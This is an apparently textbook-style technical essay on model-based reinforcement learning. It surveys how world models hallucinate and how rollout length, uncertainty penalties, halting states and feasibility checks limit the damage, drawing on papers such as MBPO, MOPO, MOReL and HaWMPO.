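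The trained models failed in ways that their average errors did not show. One model was trained on random play, in which the agent rarely picks up the key. Its average errors were small, but at the moment of pickup it predicted a value of 0.19 for the "carrying" variable. The planner treated the door as passable only above 0.5, and the agent never reached the goal. Another model was trained only on the six relevant variables and had the lowest error on them, but it succeeded in just 4% of episodes because its rollouts drifted away from its training data. An engineer should therefore measure error at the rare events on which a plan depends, such as a door opening, as well as average error over the relevant variables.

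Larger models also show a weak link between one-step error and planning. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) examines models that predict a latent summary of the next image. A 93% cut in one-step error on the TwoRoom task improved planning less than a 0.3% cut did on OGBench-Cube. The errors removed may have been in transitions the planner never visits, or the search, rather than the model, may have limited planning. The study did not measure error over whole rollouts, which, according to the paper, would settle how far its result applies.

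### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang studied where a large visual model goes wrong. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking machines, mazes and Atari games. Every frame includes the true action and reward, and every task has a working simulator. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model, based on Dreamer 4, on 200 of the tasks and set aside the other ten for later.

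Their model works in three stages. An encoder compresses each frame into a latent state, a dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the action, and a decoder turns the prediction back into an image. Hansen and Wang describe three kinds of hallucination:

- In *perceptual* hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before any prediction takes place. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
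- In *action-marginalised* hallucination, the model ignores the action and produces a plausible video of what usually happens. Shuffling the actions between examples exposes the fault, because the prediction error hardly changes.
- In *scene-diverging* hallucination, the rollout comes to include impossible events, such as a ball in *Pong* that jumps back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. The *round-trip residual* measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. *Flow instability* applies to models that, like this one, refine random noise into a prediction over several passes, and it measures how much the prediction still changes in the later passes. *Inter-seed variance* is the spread between predictions that start from different random noise. Because busy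 scenes raise all three signals, Hansen and Wang divide each one by the amount of motion in the scene.

On 9,000 held-out clips of 24 frames each, the rank correlation between each signal and rollout quality was about 0.8 in absolute value. Hansen and Wang also tested how well the signals and some simpler measures identify the tasks on which the model ignores actions or predicts no better than a frozen frame. In this table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

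| Predictor | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

These scores are good, but they compare whole tasks. An agent deciding whether to trust the next ten steps needs a warning that works within a task, which the table does not measure.

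### Is hallucination a matter of data coverage?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a data problem, concentrated in situations that the training data hardly cover. Their evidence is strong for perceptual hallucination. The encoder and decoder reproduced frames from familiar tasks with an image quality of 38 decibels (higher is better) and frames from the ten new tasks with 17. Brief further training on the new tasks raised the second figure to 38.

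Rebalancing the existing data also helped. When training sampled tasks, rather than frames, with equal probability, the model became more sensitive to actions and its rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels. Extra training alone does not explain the change in sensitivity, because the same amount of extra training with the old sampling left the dynamics network almost as insensitive to actions as before.

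The table above fits the claim less well. Direct measures of coverage do worst on diverging scenes, though they should predict failure best if gaps in the data were the whole explanation. The number of frames is a crude measure, because a thousand near-identical frames cover very little. Distance to the nearest training examples is a fairer one, but it too does far worse than scene motion, which doesn't measure coverage. Scene motion may predict failure well partly because of how divergence is defined, since a frozen frame is hard to beat where little moves. The same definition might account for some of the signals' success, because Hansen and Wang divide them by motion. Still, the result is more consistent with Lambert and Pister's finding that the system matters most than with an explanation from coverage alone.

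In the most practical test, Hansen and Wang used several methods to collect 50 real trajectories for each of the ten new tasks, then trained the model further on each method's data. One method, which they call curiosity, uses the model to find action sequences with a high round-trip residual and then runs them in the simulator, so that the agent gathers data where the model is likely to be wrong. The planner then attempted the tasks with each retrained model. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.12.

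| Further training data | Rollout quality against a frozen frame (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All of these together | +4.0 | 0.39 |

With 50 trajectories per task, data collected through curiosity, without an expert, gave about 90% of the score that expert or human data gave. Data from random actions improved the rollouts by 15 decibels but lowered the planning score. More accurate video again did not lead to better plans, at least when the new data contained little of what a competent agent would do. The model may not be the only cause, because the planner starts its search from a policy trained to imitate recorded actions, and random actions are poor examples. Each score also comes from only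 three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be noise. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots.

### Training a model on its own outputs

Some drift would remain however much real data the engineer collected. Talvitie's 2014 paper *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* shows this with a small game called Mini-Golf, in which the agent hits a ball into a wall. The model predicts each pixel from a patch of the two previous frames that is seven pixels wide, but it would take a patch nine pixels wide to show whether the ball is about to hit the wall. As a result, the model sometimes predicts a stray black pixel beside the ball. Real frames never contain stray pixels, so the model was never trained on what follows one. It produces more of them, and within a few steps the image is noise.

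Talvitie's remedy, *hallucinated replay*, adds the model's own outputs to its training inputs. It takes a recorded step, replaces a recent real frame with the model's prediction of that frame, and keeps the real next frame as the correct answer. The trained model still produces the stray pixel, but now predicts that stray pixels will disappear. In the error formula, the fresh error ε stays about the same and the growth factor L falls.

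The agent played no better than random when its models were trained only on real frames. With hallucinated replay it played almost perfectly, although the models' one-step predictions were no more accurate and in one variant were much worse. Talvitie later proved that error measured on the model's own outputs bounds errors in value more tightly than one-step error does, when the environment is deterministic and actions are chosen without looking at the state.

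In an environment with real randomness, the method can teach the model false dynamics. If the model's coin lands heads and the recorded coin landed tails, the model learns that a coin lying heads up will turn over by itself. The method also slows learning when an accurate model is achievable. In a simple shooting game whose dynamics the model could represent exactly, ordinary training gave better results.

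Long training rollouts can set off a feedback loop. Late in a rollout, an early model may predict a screen so garbled that the shooting game's targets are missing, while the real screen still shows them. Training on that pair teaches the model that targets appear from nowhere, which makes its next rollouts worse and its next training examples more misleading. With training rollouts of up to 15 steps, the agent's performance improved and then fell sharply, even though a perfect model was possible. Talvitie avoided the loop by training a separate model for each step of the rollout, which multiplies the number of models to train. Shorter training rollouts also worked, and the shortest did best in that experiment, but Talvitie had no principled way to choose their length.

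## Choosing how many steps to imagine

Talvitie found no principled way to set the length of a training rollout, and an engineer who uses a finished model to train or guide an agent faces a similar choice. Each extra imagined step adds model error. But an agent that stops early has to rely on an estimate of all the reward that would have followed.

### A safe horizon

Nearly every imperfect model ranks some policies wrongly, but many of these mistakes are too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore introduces a tolerance, ε. A model is *ε-exploitable* if one policy is better than another by more than ε in the real environment but worse by more than ε in the model.

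Let δ be the model's worst one-step error. For a given state and action, the error is the *total variation distance* between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If rewards also lie between 0 and 1, the model is not ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

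H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

For ε = 1, which is the most the agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Worst one-step error δ | Safe horizon H | Highest safe γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 |

If the tolerated loss ε is fixed, a model that is ten times more accurate allows a horizon only about three times longer. Over h steps, the model diverges from the world with a probability of about hδ, and a divergence can reduce later reward by up to h. The worst loss therefore grows roughly as δh². Setting that equal to ε gives h = √(ε/δ), a simpler and slightly stricter rule that the paper also proves. If the designer instead tolerates a loss of 10% of the largest possible return, which grows with h, the horizon grows almost in proportion to the accuracy, from about 12 at δ = 0.01 to 112 at δ = 0.001.

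The proof starts from a known bound B on the gap between a policy's real return and its return in the model. If one policy's real return is more than ε higher than another's, but its return in the model is more than ε lower, the two policies' gaps add up to more than 2ε. At least one gap then exceeds ε, which is impossible if B is at most ε. A small example shows that safety cannot be guaranteed in general at any longer horizon. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a good state, where one button is harmless and the other has a probability δ of sending it permanently to a state with no reward. If the model swaps the two buttons, the reversal is as large as the bound allows.

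The formula is hard to apply to a real model because δ is the worst error over every state and action. The delivery robot's model predicts that the fire door will open with probability 1, but the real probability is 0, so δ is 1. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is then two steps, however well the model predicts the rest of the building. An engineer can't measure δ from records, since the worst error may be in a state that the agent has never visited. Total variation error also doesn't reflect distance, so a robot model that predicts one exact position has an error of 1 whether it is a millimetre or a kilometre out.

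Even when δ is known, the bound can be very conservative. In two of the paper's small examples, with γ = 0.9, the largest reversal was 4.35 against a bound of 8.52 in one and 0.66 against a bound of 8.79 in the other.

H also limits the discount factor, not the length of a rollout. Lowering γ to compensate for a poor model makes the agent give less weight to distant rewards, which may be the ones its designers wanted it to earn. The alternative is to keep γ high and shorten the rollouts.

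### Short rollouts from real states

MBPO, introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), takes this second course. It starts each rollout from a state the agent has really visited and runs it for only k steps. For every real step, it draws 400 stored states at random and runs the current policy from each in an ensemble of seven networks. It then updates the policy and its value estimates on the imagined steps, typically 20 to 40 times. The value estimates stand in for the rewards after step k, so the agent still gets long-term guidance.

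Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on the policy's real return. Let m be the model's average one-step error on data from the policy that collected the records, d the largest change in action probabilities since then, and R the largest reward. The real return is at least the return estimated from the branched rollouts minus

2R/(1−γ) × [γ^(k+1)·d/(1−γ) + (γ^k + 2)·d + k(m + 2d)].

The first term in the bracket accounts for starting from states that the old policy visited instead of those the new one would visit. It shrinks as the rollouts get longer, because the new policy has more time to move away from the old states. The second term accounts for the two policies choosing different actions, and only part of it shrinks with rollout length. The third term is the model's error, which grows with every imagined step. This term includes 2d because the model has only been fitted to the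 old policy's data, and the proof uses a worst-case assumption about its error elsewhere.

Going from k steps to k+1 lowers the first two terms by a total of γ^k·d and raises the third by m + 2d. Since γ^k is at most 1, the rise is at least twice the fall, even if the model has no error on the old data. The bound is therefore best at k = 0, which means not using the model.

Janner and colleagues suspected that the assumption behind the 2d term was too pessimistic, so they measured how well models generalise to new policies. They trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and recorded the model's error under each later version. The error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

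This suggests replacing m + 2d with m′, the model's error under the current policy. An extra step improves the revised bound whenever γ^k·d is greater than m′. If γ is 0.99 and d is 0.1, the best length is 69 steps when m′ is 0.05, 11 steps when it is 0.09, and zero when it is 0.1 or more. So the model is worth using only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy, and a small difference in error can greatly change the best length.

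Janner and colleagues set k, the number of imagined steps, by hand. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they raised k from 1 to 15 between the 20,000th and the 100,000th real step. On other tasks they kept it at 1 or raised it to 25.

On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, the same learning method without a model, did after 3 million. Extra updates alone do not explain the difference, since SAC improved only slightly when given as many updates per real step. On Hopper, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the policy learned better from shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful.

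Janner and colleagues also checked whether policies were exploiting errors in the model. On Hopper, predicted and real returns were closely correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. In *Doom*, by contrast, the controllers with the best imagined scores did worst in the real game. Short rollouts from real states give a policy few chances to reach states where the model is badly wrong.

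### The estimate at the end of a rollout

A rollout of k steps estimates the value of its starting state as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_(k−1) + γ^k × (estimated value of the last state).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value estimate for the last imagined state has a weight of 0.99 after one step, 0.86 after 15 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. A one-step rollout contains little model error, but its accuracy depends almost entirely on this bootstrapped estimate.

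That estimate may have no basis in experience. Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that a step to the left takes it inside a wall. The robot can never get there, so no real reward ever corrects the value stored for that position. If that value is high, the learning rule raises the value of standing beside the wall, and the robot goes there instead of delivering its parcel. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) call such values hallucinated in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. They hypothesise, as they first did in a 2020 version of the work, that planning goes wrong when it moves the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones.

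They tested it in BorderWorld, a grid of 42 by 42 squares with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent can't enter. They gave the agent a model that was perfect except that it predicted steps into the border, and they set all initial values to 1, which made the border look attractive. They compared versions of Dyna that imagined forwards or backwards. A backward model takes a state and an action and predicts where the agent came from. One version of Dyna uses this model to work back several steps from a real state. It updates the value of each imagined earlier state towards the value of that real state, so no real state's value depends on an imagined one.

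This version and a simpler one that imagined only one step back both learned to reach the goal. The other three versions, which moved real values towards simulated ones, improved a little and then stalled. Their value maps had high values beside the border, where there was no reward.

Aminmansour and colleagues built BorderWorld to produce this failure, so they also tried three standard tasks with models learned from data. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the same three versions did worse than Q-learning, a method that uses no model. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, two of the three did better than Q-learning. Hallucinated values don't explain every result. The single-step backward version avoids them but also did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, probably because it spread reward information too slowly.

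The correct prediction for a backward model depends on which policy collected the data, because different policies reach the same state by different routes. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by collecting all the model's data with one fixed policy, which a learning agent usually can't do.

### Failure with a perfect model

Short rollouts can fail even when the model is perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed this for *offline* learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of records and can't act in the environment during training.

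Suppose the records cover only the ground floor and every rollout lasts five steps. The fifth stair is exactly five steps from the nearest recorded state. Some rollouts end there, and the learning rule uses the stair's value to update the state before it. But no rollout reaches the stair early enough to continue from it, so nothing updates the stair's own value. Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it from the records in exactly k steps, where k is the rollout length, but no policy can reach it in fewer. If the state's initial value is too high, the policy learns to head for it, more rollouts end there, and the overestimate spreads to other states.

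To separate this problem from model error, Sims and colleagues took MOBILE, a leading offline method that penalises uncertain predictions, and replaced its learned model with the true simulator, keeping the rollouts short. Without model error, there was no uncertainty to penalise. They ran the same test on their own method, RAVL, which trains several value estimates and uses the lowest. The table shows some of the scores, where 100 is roughly expert level. The data labels describe the skill of the policies that produced the records.

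| Task and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Because the penalty vanishes, the collapse affects every method that follows the same procedure and relies only on penalties for model uncertainty. Sims and colleagues conclude that those penalties had kept edge-of-reach values low by accident. A learned model is usually least certain far from its training data, and that is also where rollouts tend to end in edge-of-reach states.

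Two further checks support this explanation. With learned models and no penalty, the value estimates grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million could explain them, but the imagined rewards stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional world with exact dynamics, Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone. This eliminated the failure, even though those states made up only 0.4% of the states in training.

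The damage varies by task. On two of the three Halfcheetah datasets, MOBILE did about as well with the true simulator as with its learned model. Sims and colleagues point out that learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate. With a poorer model, an engineer may face both edge-of-reach states and serious prediction errors.

One likely reason MBPO succeeded with one-step rollouts is that its agent kept acting in the real environment. If the agent overvalued a state just outside its recorded data, it would go there, and the visit would make that state a starting point for new rollouts. This correction works only for states the agent can reach and values highly. An agent avoids states it undervalues, so it never gathers the experience that would raise its estimates.

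### Letting uncertainty end the rollout

A fixed length is the same for every starting state, though a model may be accurate for hundreds of steps in one corridor and wrong after two in the next. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) instead end each rollout when the networks in the ensemble disagree by more than a set limit. Their method, MACURA, which is based on MBPO, calculates this limit from the first predictions in each batch of rollouts. It finds the level of disagreement that 95% of them stay below, averages this level over all the batches so far, and multiplies the average by a factor that the engineer chooses. No rollout runs for more than ten steps, because small errors add up even when each prediction looks acceptable.

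MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most of the simulated robot tasks, especially the complex ones. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot with many joints, learning became unstable if the factor was too high, as expected from model exploitation, but also if it was too low. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that the strict limits set by a low factor left too narrow a range of imagined data, and that the value estimates overfitted to it. A threshold that stayed constant throughout training also did badly, and learning broke down when they replaced their measure of disagreement with an older one. Adaptive lengths therefore depend heavily on how well the uncertainty measure tracks real error.

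MACURA still keeps its rollouts short. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) removes the cap of a few steps. Most offline methods are *conservative*, meaning they penalise unfamiliar actions or keep rollouts short. The paper's method, NEUBAY, does neither. It trains an ensemble of 100 networks and treats each one as a possible version of the world. Every rollout starts from a recorded state and stays in one version. The policy has a memory, so it can infer from experience which version it is in and adapt.

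A rollout ends when disagreement exceeds a threshold taken from the records, or when the episode ends. In the main experiments, the threshold was the highest disagreement on any recorded state and action. On nearly all the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest rollouts lasted 256 to 1,000 steps. Ni and colleagues describe 64 to 512 steps as routine. These figures are 75th percentiles, so three-quarters of the rollouts on a given task were no longer than that task's figure.

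Stricter thresholds made the rollouts shorter and the results much worse. In the table, a 99% threshold stops a rollout once disagreement exceeds its 99th percentile over the recorded state-action pairs. The scores are averages over each group of tasks.

| Threshold | D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99% | 45.1 | 36.3 |
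| 90% | 22.5 | 16.7 |

At 90%, the score fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets. These shorter rollouts stayed where the model was most certain, so model error is an unlikely cause. The estimated values were far above what the policies earned, as one would expect if the agent relied too much on the value at the end of each rollout.

To keep long rollouts stable, Ni and colleagues added *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network and so limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, the predicted states in their main example grew out of control after about ten steps. Predictions that stay within bounds can still be wrong, so the uncertainty threshold is still necessary. Cutting the ensemble from 100 networks to 5 lowered the average score on D4RL locomotion from 80.1 to 65.9.

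NEUBAY had the best mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. Conservative methods still did better on average in every group of tasks. The best of them scored 83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1 on D4RL locomotion and 73.3 against 64.7 on NeoRL. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, the best other model-based method scored 64.9 and NEUBAY scored 28.8.

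The kind of data partly explains this pattern. Ni and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two slot machines, with records of only one. A strongly conservative agent always plays the machine it knows. An agent trained to adapt tries the other one briefly and keeps playing it if it pays better. The adaptive agent loses little if the known machine is better and gains a lot if it isn't, so this approach should do best when the records contain few good actions.

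NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, such as those from random play, and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately varied behaviour. Where the behaviour was narrow, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. On the medium Hopper data it scored 54.2, and adding a penalty for uncertainty raised this to 105.8. The same penalty lowered its AntMaze scores, so a lack of caution can't be the only reason for its weak results there.

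Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. Developers of the rival methods commonly do the same, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But someone who has only recorded data can't tune a method this way, and may get lower scores than the paper reports.

Dreamer 4, a *Minecraft* agent from 2025, is evidence on a larger scale that a policy can improve without practice in the real environment. The agent sometimes obtains diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The imagined horizon does not have to cover the whole task, because learned value estimates predict the reward that comes after each rollout, as they do in MBPO. The agent also learned from extensive records of human play, so much of what it imagined probably resembled something in them. A robotics team with ten hours of data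 can't assume that its model's rollouts will resemble the data as closely.

### Fixed or adaptive length

For an agent that keeps collecting real experience, a fixed rollout length is the sensible starting point. The engineer can begin with one step and lengthen the rollouts for as long as the return in the real environment improves. MBPO got much of its benefit from the first imagined step, and the agent corrects many of the values that short rollouts get wrong when it visits those states in the real environment.

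Adaptive lengths are worth the extra work when the model's accuracy varies a lot across states and its uncertainty measure tracks that variation. Engineers should check the second condition on held-out trajectories from the same task, by testing whether disagreement among the networks rises before the predictions go wrong. If the networks share a mistake, their disagreement will stay low and the rollout will continue despite the error. A maximum length limits the damage, and it can be high if the rollouts stay accurate to that depth.

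An agent that learns only from records shouldn't rely on short fixed rollouts alone. If the records are narrow, a conservative method that also keeps value estimates low at the ends of rollouts is safer. If the records are varied, or contain few good actions, it is worth trying long rollouts that stop when the model becomes too uncertain.

In every case, the engineer should log the value estimates alongside the real return, or the return in a trusted simulator if real trials are impossible. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no state can be worth more than 100, so any higher estimate is wrong. If the estimates keep climbing while the return falls, the engineer should repeat the same training with longer rollouts before blaming the model and shortening them. The fault may lie in the value estimates at the ends of the rollouts, in which case shortening the rollouts will make it worse.

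## Penalising or rejecting predictions the model cannot support

Cutting a rollout short limits how far errors can build up, but the agent still collects full reward for everything it imagined before the cut. Engineers can also penalise doubtful predictions, usually by subtracting from the imagined reward. Some newer methods train a separate network to recognise bad predictions, and then exclude them from planning or give them less weight in training.

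### Subtracting a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to learning from fixed records by changing the imagined reward. Instead of r, the agent receives

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates how wrong the model may be about action a in state s, and λ sets the price of that uncertainty.

The agent's choice of plan can depend heavily on λ. Suppose the delivery robot has never tried the fire door, and its five networks predict an average chance of 0.6 that it opens, with a spread of 0.26. Trying the door is then worth 0.6 × 0.886 + 0.4 × 0.630 = 0.784, compared with 0.740 for going round. Let u be the spread, and assume the model is certain about every other step. The door is at the eighth step, where the discount is 0.923, so the penalty lowers the value of trying it by about 0.24λ.

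| λ | Try the door | Go round | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.74 | Try the door |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | Try the door |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.74 | Go round |

The preference flips at a λ of about 0.18. The more cautious robot saves 0.11 on the trip if the door is locked, but if the door opens, it loses 0.15 without ever finding out.

Setting λ = γ/(1−γ) guarantees that a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its real return, provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u never understates the model's one-step error, measured as total variation distance. No state is worth more than 1/(1−γ), so a wrong prediction of the next state can inflate the estimate of later reward by at most u/(1−γ). After discounting by one step, this is no more than the penalty λu. Yu and colleagues deduce that the agent's real return is at least that of any other policy minus twice that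 policy's total penalty. The policy that collected the records should have a small penalty, so the agent should do about as well as that policy or better.

At γ = 0.99, however, this λ is 99, and an error of 0.01 would cancel nearly all the reward that a step can bring. Nor does anyone have a u that is certain never to understate the error. Yu and colleagues therefore chose λ by hand. For u they used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output, which they admit has no theoretical guarantee. MOPO's original penalty was thus not based on disagreement between networks, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the typical basis for such penalties. A predicted standard deviation includes randomness in the world, so predictions about a door that staff leave unlocked six days in ten would still be penalised however often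 the robot had tried it.

MOPO scored higher than plain MBPO on 11 of 12 benchmark datasets. On the exception, Hopper with medium and expert data, it scored 24 against MBPO's 56, and a policy that copied the recorded actions scored 112. Yu and colleagues also tested MOPO on a task that copying could not solve. They took records of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MBPO averaged 2,971 and MOPO averaged 4,017. An agent trained with a penalty can therefore still go beyond the behaviour in its records. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to policies for real robots.

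### Ending the rollout in a bad state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a graded penalty. A detector classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. If the policy reaches an unknown pair, the model moves it to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ on every step. With κ = 1 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards from HALT total −100. In the practical version, a pair is unknown if the predictions of any two of four networks differ by more than a tuned threshold.

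A robot under this rule avoids an unknown door, whatever lies beyond it. Yu and colleagues argue that a softer penalty is better here because it lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground. But MOReL's pessimism also has less effect the later a policy meets an unknown state-action pair. Kidambi and colleagues prove that this pessimism undervalues a policy by at most an amount proportional to γ^T, where T is the number of steps before the first unknown pair. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.90 after 10 steps and below 0.01 after 500.

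Without the safeguard, the same planner learned well at first, but its real return could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement on three of four simulated robots. With the safeguard, learning stayed steady, and the return in the pessimistic model never rose far above the real return. MOReL averaged 64 on the benchmark, compared with 37 for MOPO.

These scores do not establish that halting a rollout works better than subtracting a penalty from the reward. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that MOReL's own code had no HALT state and used a penalty markedly different from the published one. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout and sets all later rewards to zero. This deters an agent only if it could otherwise expect positive rewards. An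 agent that receives a negative reward at every step would gain by halting.

### Rejecting targets the agent cannot reach

A predicted state can be familiar from the records and still be impossible to reach. In SwordShieldMonster, a small grid game, the agent has to collect a sword and a shield, in either order, before it meets a monster. It can't drop either one, so once it has the sword, it can't reach any state without the sword for the rest of the episode. The records may still contain many such states, so a penalty for uncertainty could easily miss a prediction that the agent will return to one.

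In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) call these states *temporarily infeasible* targets. A target is any state, or set of states, that a planner's model proposes as a next step or a subgoal. *Permanently infeasible* targets, such as a grid with no agent in it, don't exist in the environment at all.

Their remedy is an extra network, the *feasibility evaluator*, which estimates the number of steps D that the agent's policy needs to get from state s to target g. It learns from each real move from s to s′ by the rule

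D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ matches the target and infinite if the episode ended somewhere else. If the target is unreachable, nothing ever sets the distance to 0, and repeated updates push the estimate upwards. The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps, so a planner can read off the chance of arriving within a given limit. In Dyna, an imagined next state should be exactly one step away. If the evaluator puts the chance of that below 5%, the agent skips the update.

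All this works only if training includes unreachable targets. The standard method, *hindsight relabelling*, picks a state from the agent's own trajectory, often a later one, and treats it as if it had been the target. An evaluator that learns only from later states is therefore trained only on targets the agent reached. It may then assign a short distance to an impossible target, and the planner will favour that target despite the check. Zhao and colleagues argue that more training of the same kind does not fix this.

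Zhao and colleagues therefore draw half the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task and a quarter from the planner's own model. The other episodes provide temporarily infeasible targets. For example, an agent that already holds the sword cannot reach a state with only the shield, taken from an episode in which the agent picked up the shield first. The planner's model provides permanently infeasible targets, an approach they trace to Talvitie's work on training models with their own outputs.

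Zhao and colleagues ran eight experiments, with 20 training runs in each, on SwordShieldMonster and on RandDistShift, a simpler grid where the agent only has to get past lava to a goal. In six of the experiments, they added the evaluator to existing planners, and performance improved. The planners that choose subgoals also built fewer plans around impossible targets and did better on new layouts. The gains are shown as learning curves with confidence bands, without exact numbers. LEAP, a planner that commits to a chain of subgoals and fails if one of them is impossible, gained much more on RandDistShift than on SwordShieldMonster.

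This method suits grids because a simple comparison shows whether the agent has reached a target. In DreamerV2, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, internal states rarely repeat exactly, so Zhao and colleagues had to use distance measures with hand-set thresholds instead. The gains were negligible after 100,000 steps of Atari play. They suspect that DreamerV2's states had not yet settled, but they lacked the computing power for longer runs.

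### Giving unreliable rollouts less weight

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps every imagined rollout and scales its reward by how reliable the rollout looks. The agent is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A video model predicts eight frames for each block of eight actions, and a reward network estimates from those frames whether the robot has completed the task.

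To train a hallucination detector, Chen and colleagues ran recorded actions through the video model and compared its frames with the real footage. They used three measures to compare image content, scene depth and motion, and a fourth to rate image quality alone. They scaled each measure from 0 to 1, averaged the four and subtracted the result from 1. The detector learns to predict this score from the imagined frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It needs no real future frames, so it can run during imagination.

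On 50 human-labelled clips, the detector scored 0.94 at separating hallucinated from sound predictions, where 0.5 is chance. Image quality alone scored 0.31, worse than chance, but it makes up a quarter of the target score the detector is trained to predict.

The adjusted reward for a block of actions is

R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where H is the detector's score and α sets the strength of the discount. The policy learns by comparing rollouts in a group and moving towards those with above-average reward. With α = 0.3, an imagined success counts for 0.97 if H is 0.1 and for 0.73 if H is 0.9, so the policy moves further towards the more reliable one. The discount is mild. Even a completely hallucinated success keeps 70% of its reward and still ranks far above an accurately predicted failure. And if the video model invents a failure, the reward stays at 0, because scaling zero changes nothing.

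The table shows success rates in per cent on three sets of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation.

| Policy | Spatial | Goal | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training in the video model | 61.5 | 48.2 | 36.3 | 48.7 |
| After training without the detector | 69.2 | 64.0 | 49.6 | 60.9 |
| After training with the detector, α = 0.3 | 77.2 | 61.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |

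The detector accounts for 2.8 points of the 15-point gain, mostly from the Spatial tasks. The middle row appears in the paper twice, as the strongest rival method and as HaWMPO without the detector. On the Goal tasks, the detector slightly lowered the score at α = 0.3, but raising α to 1 gave 66.2. The paper is inconsistent about whether Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each set of tasks. Their main results use the Goal score for α = 0.3, so the published average does not depend on separate tuning, but an engineer with a new task would still have to find a good α.

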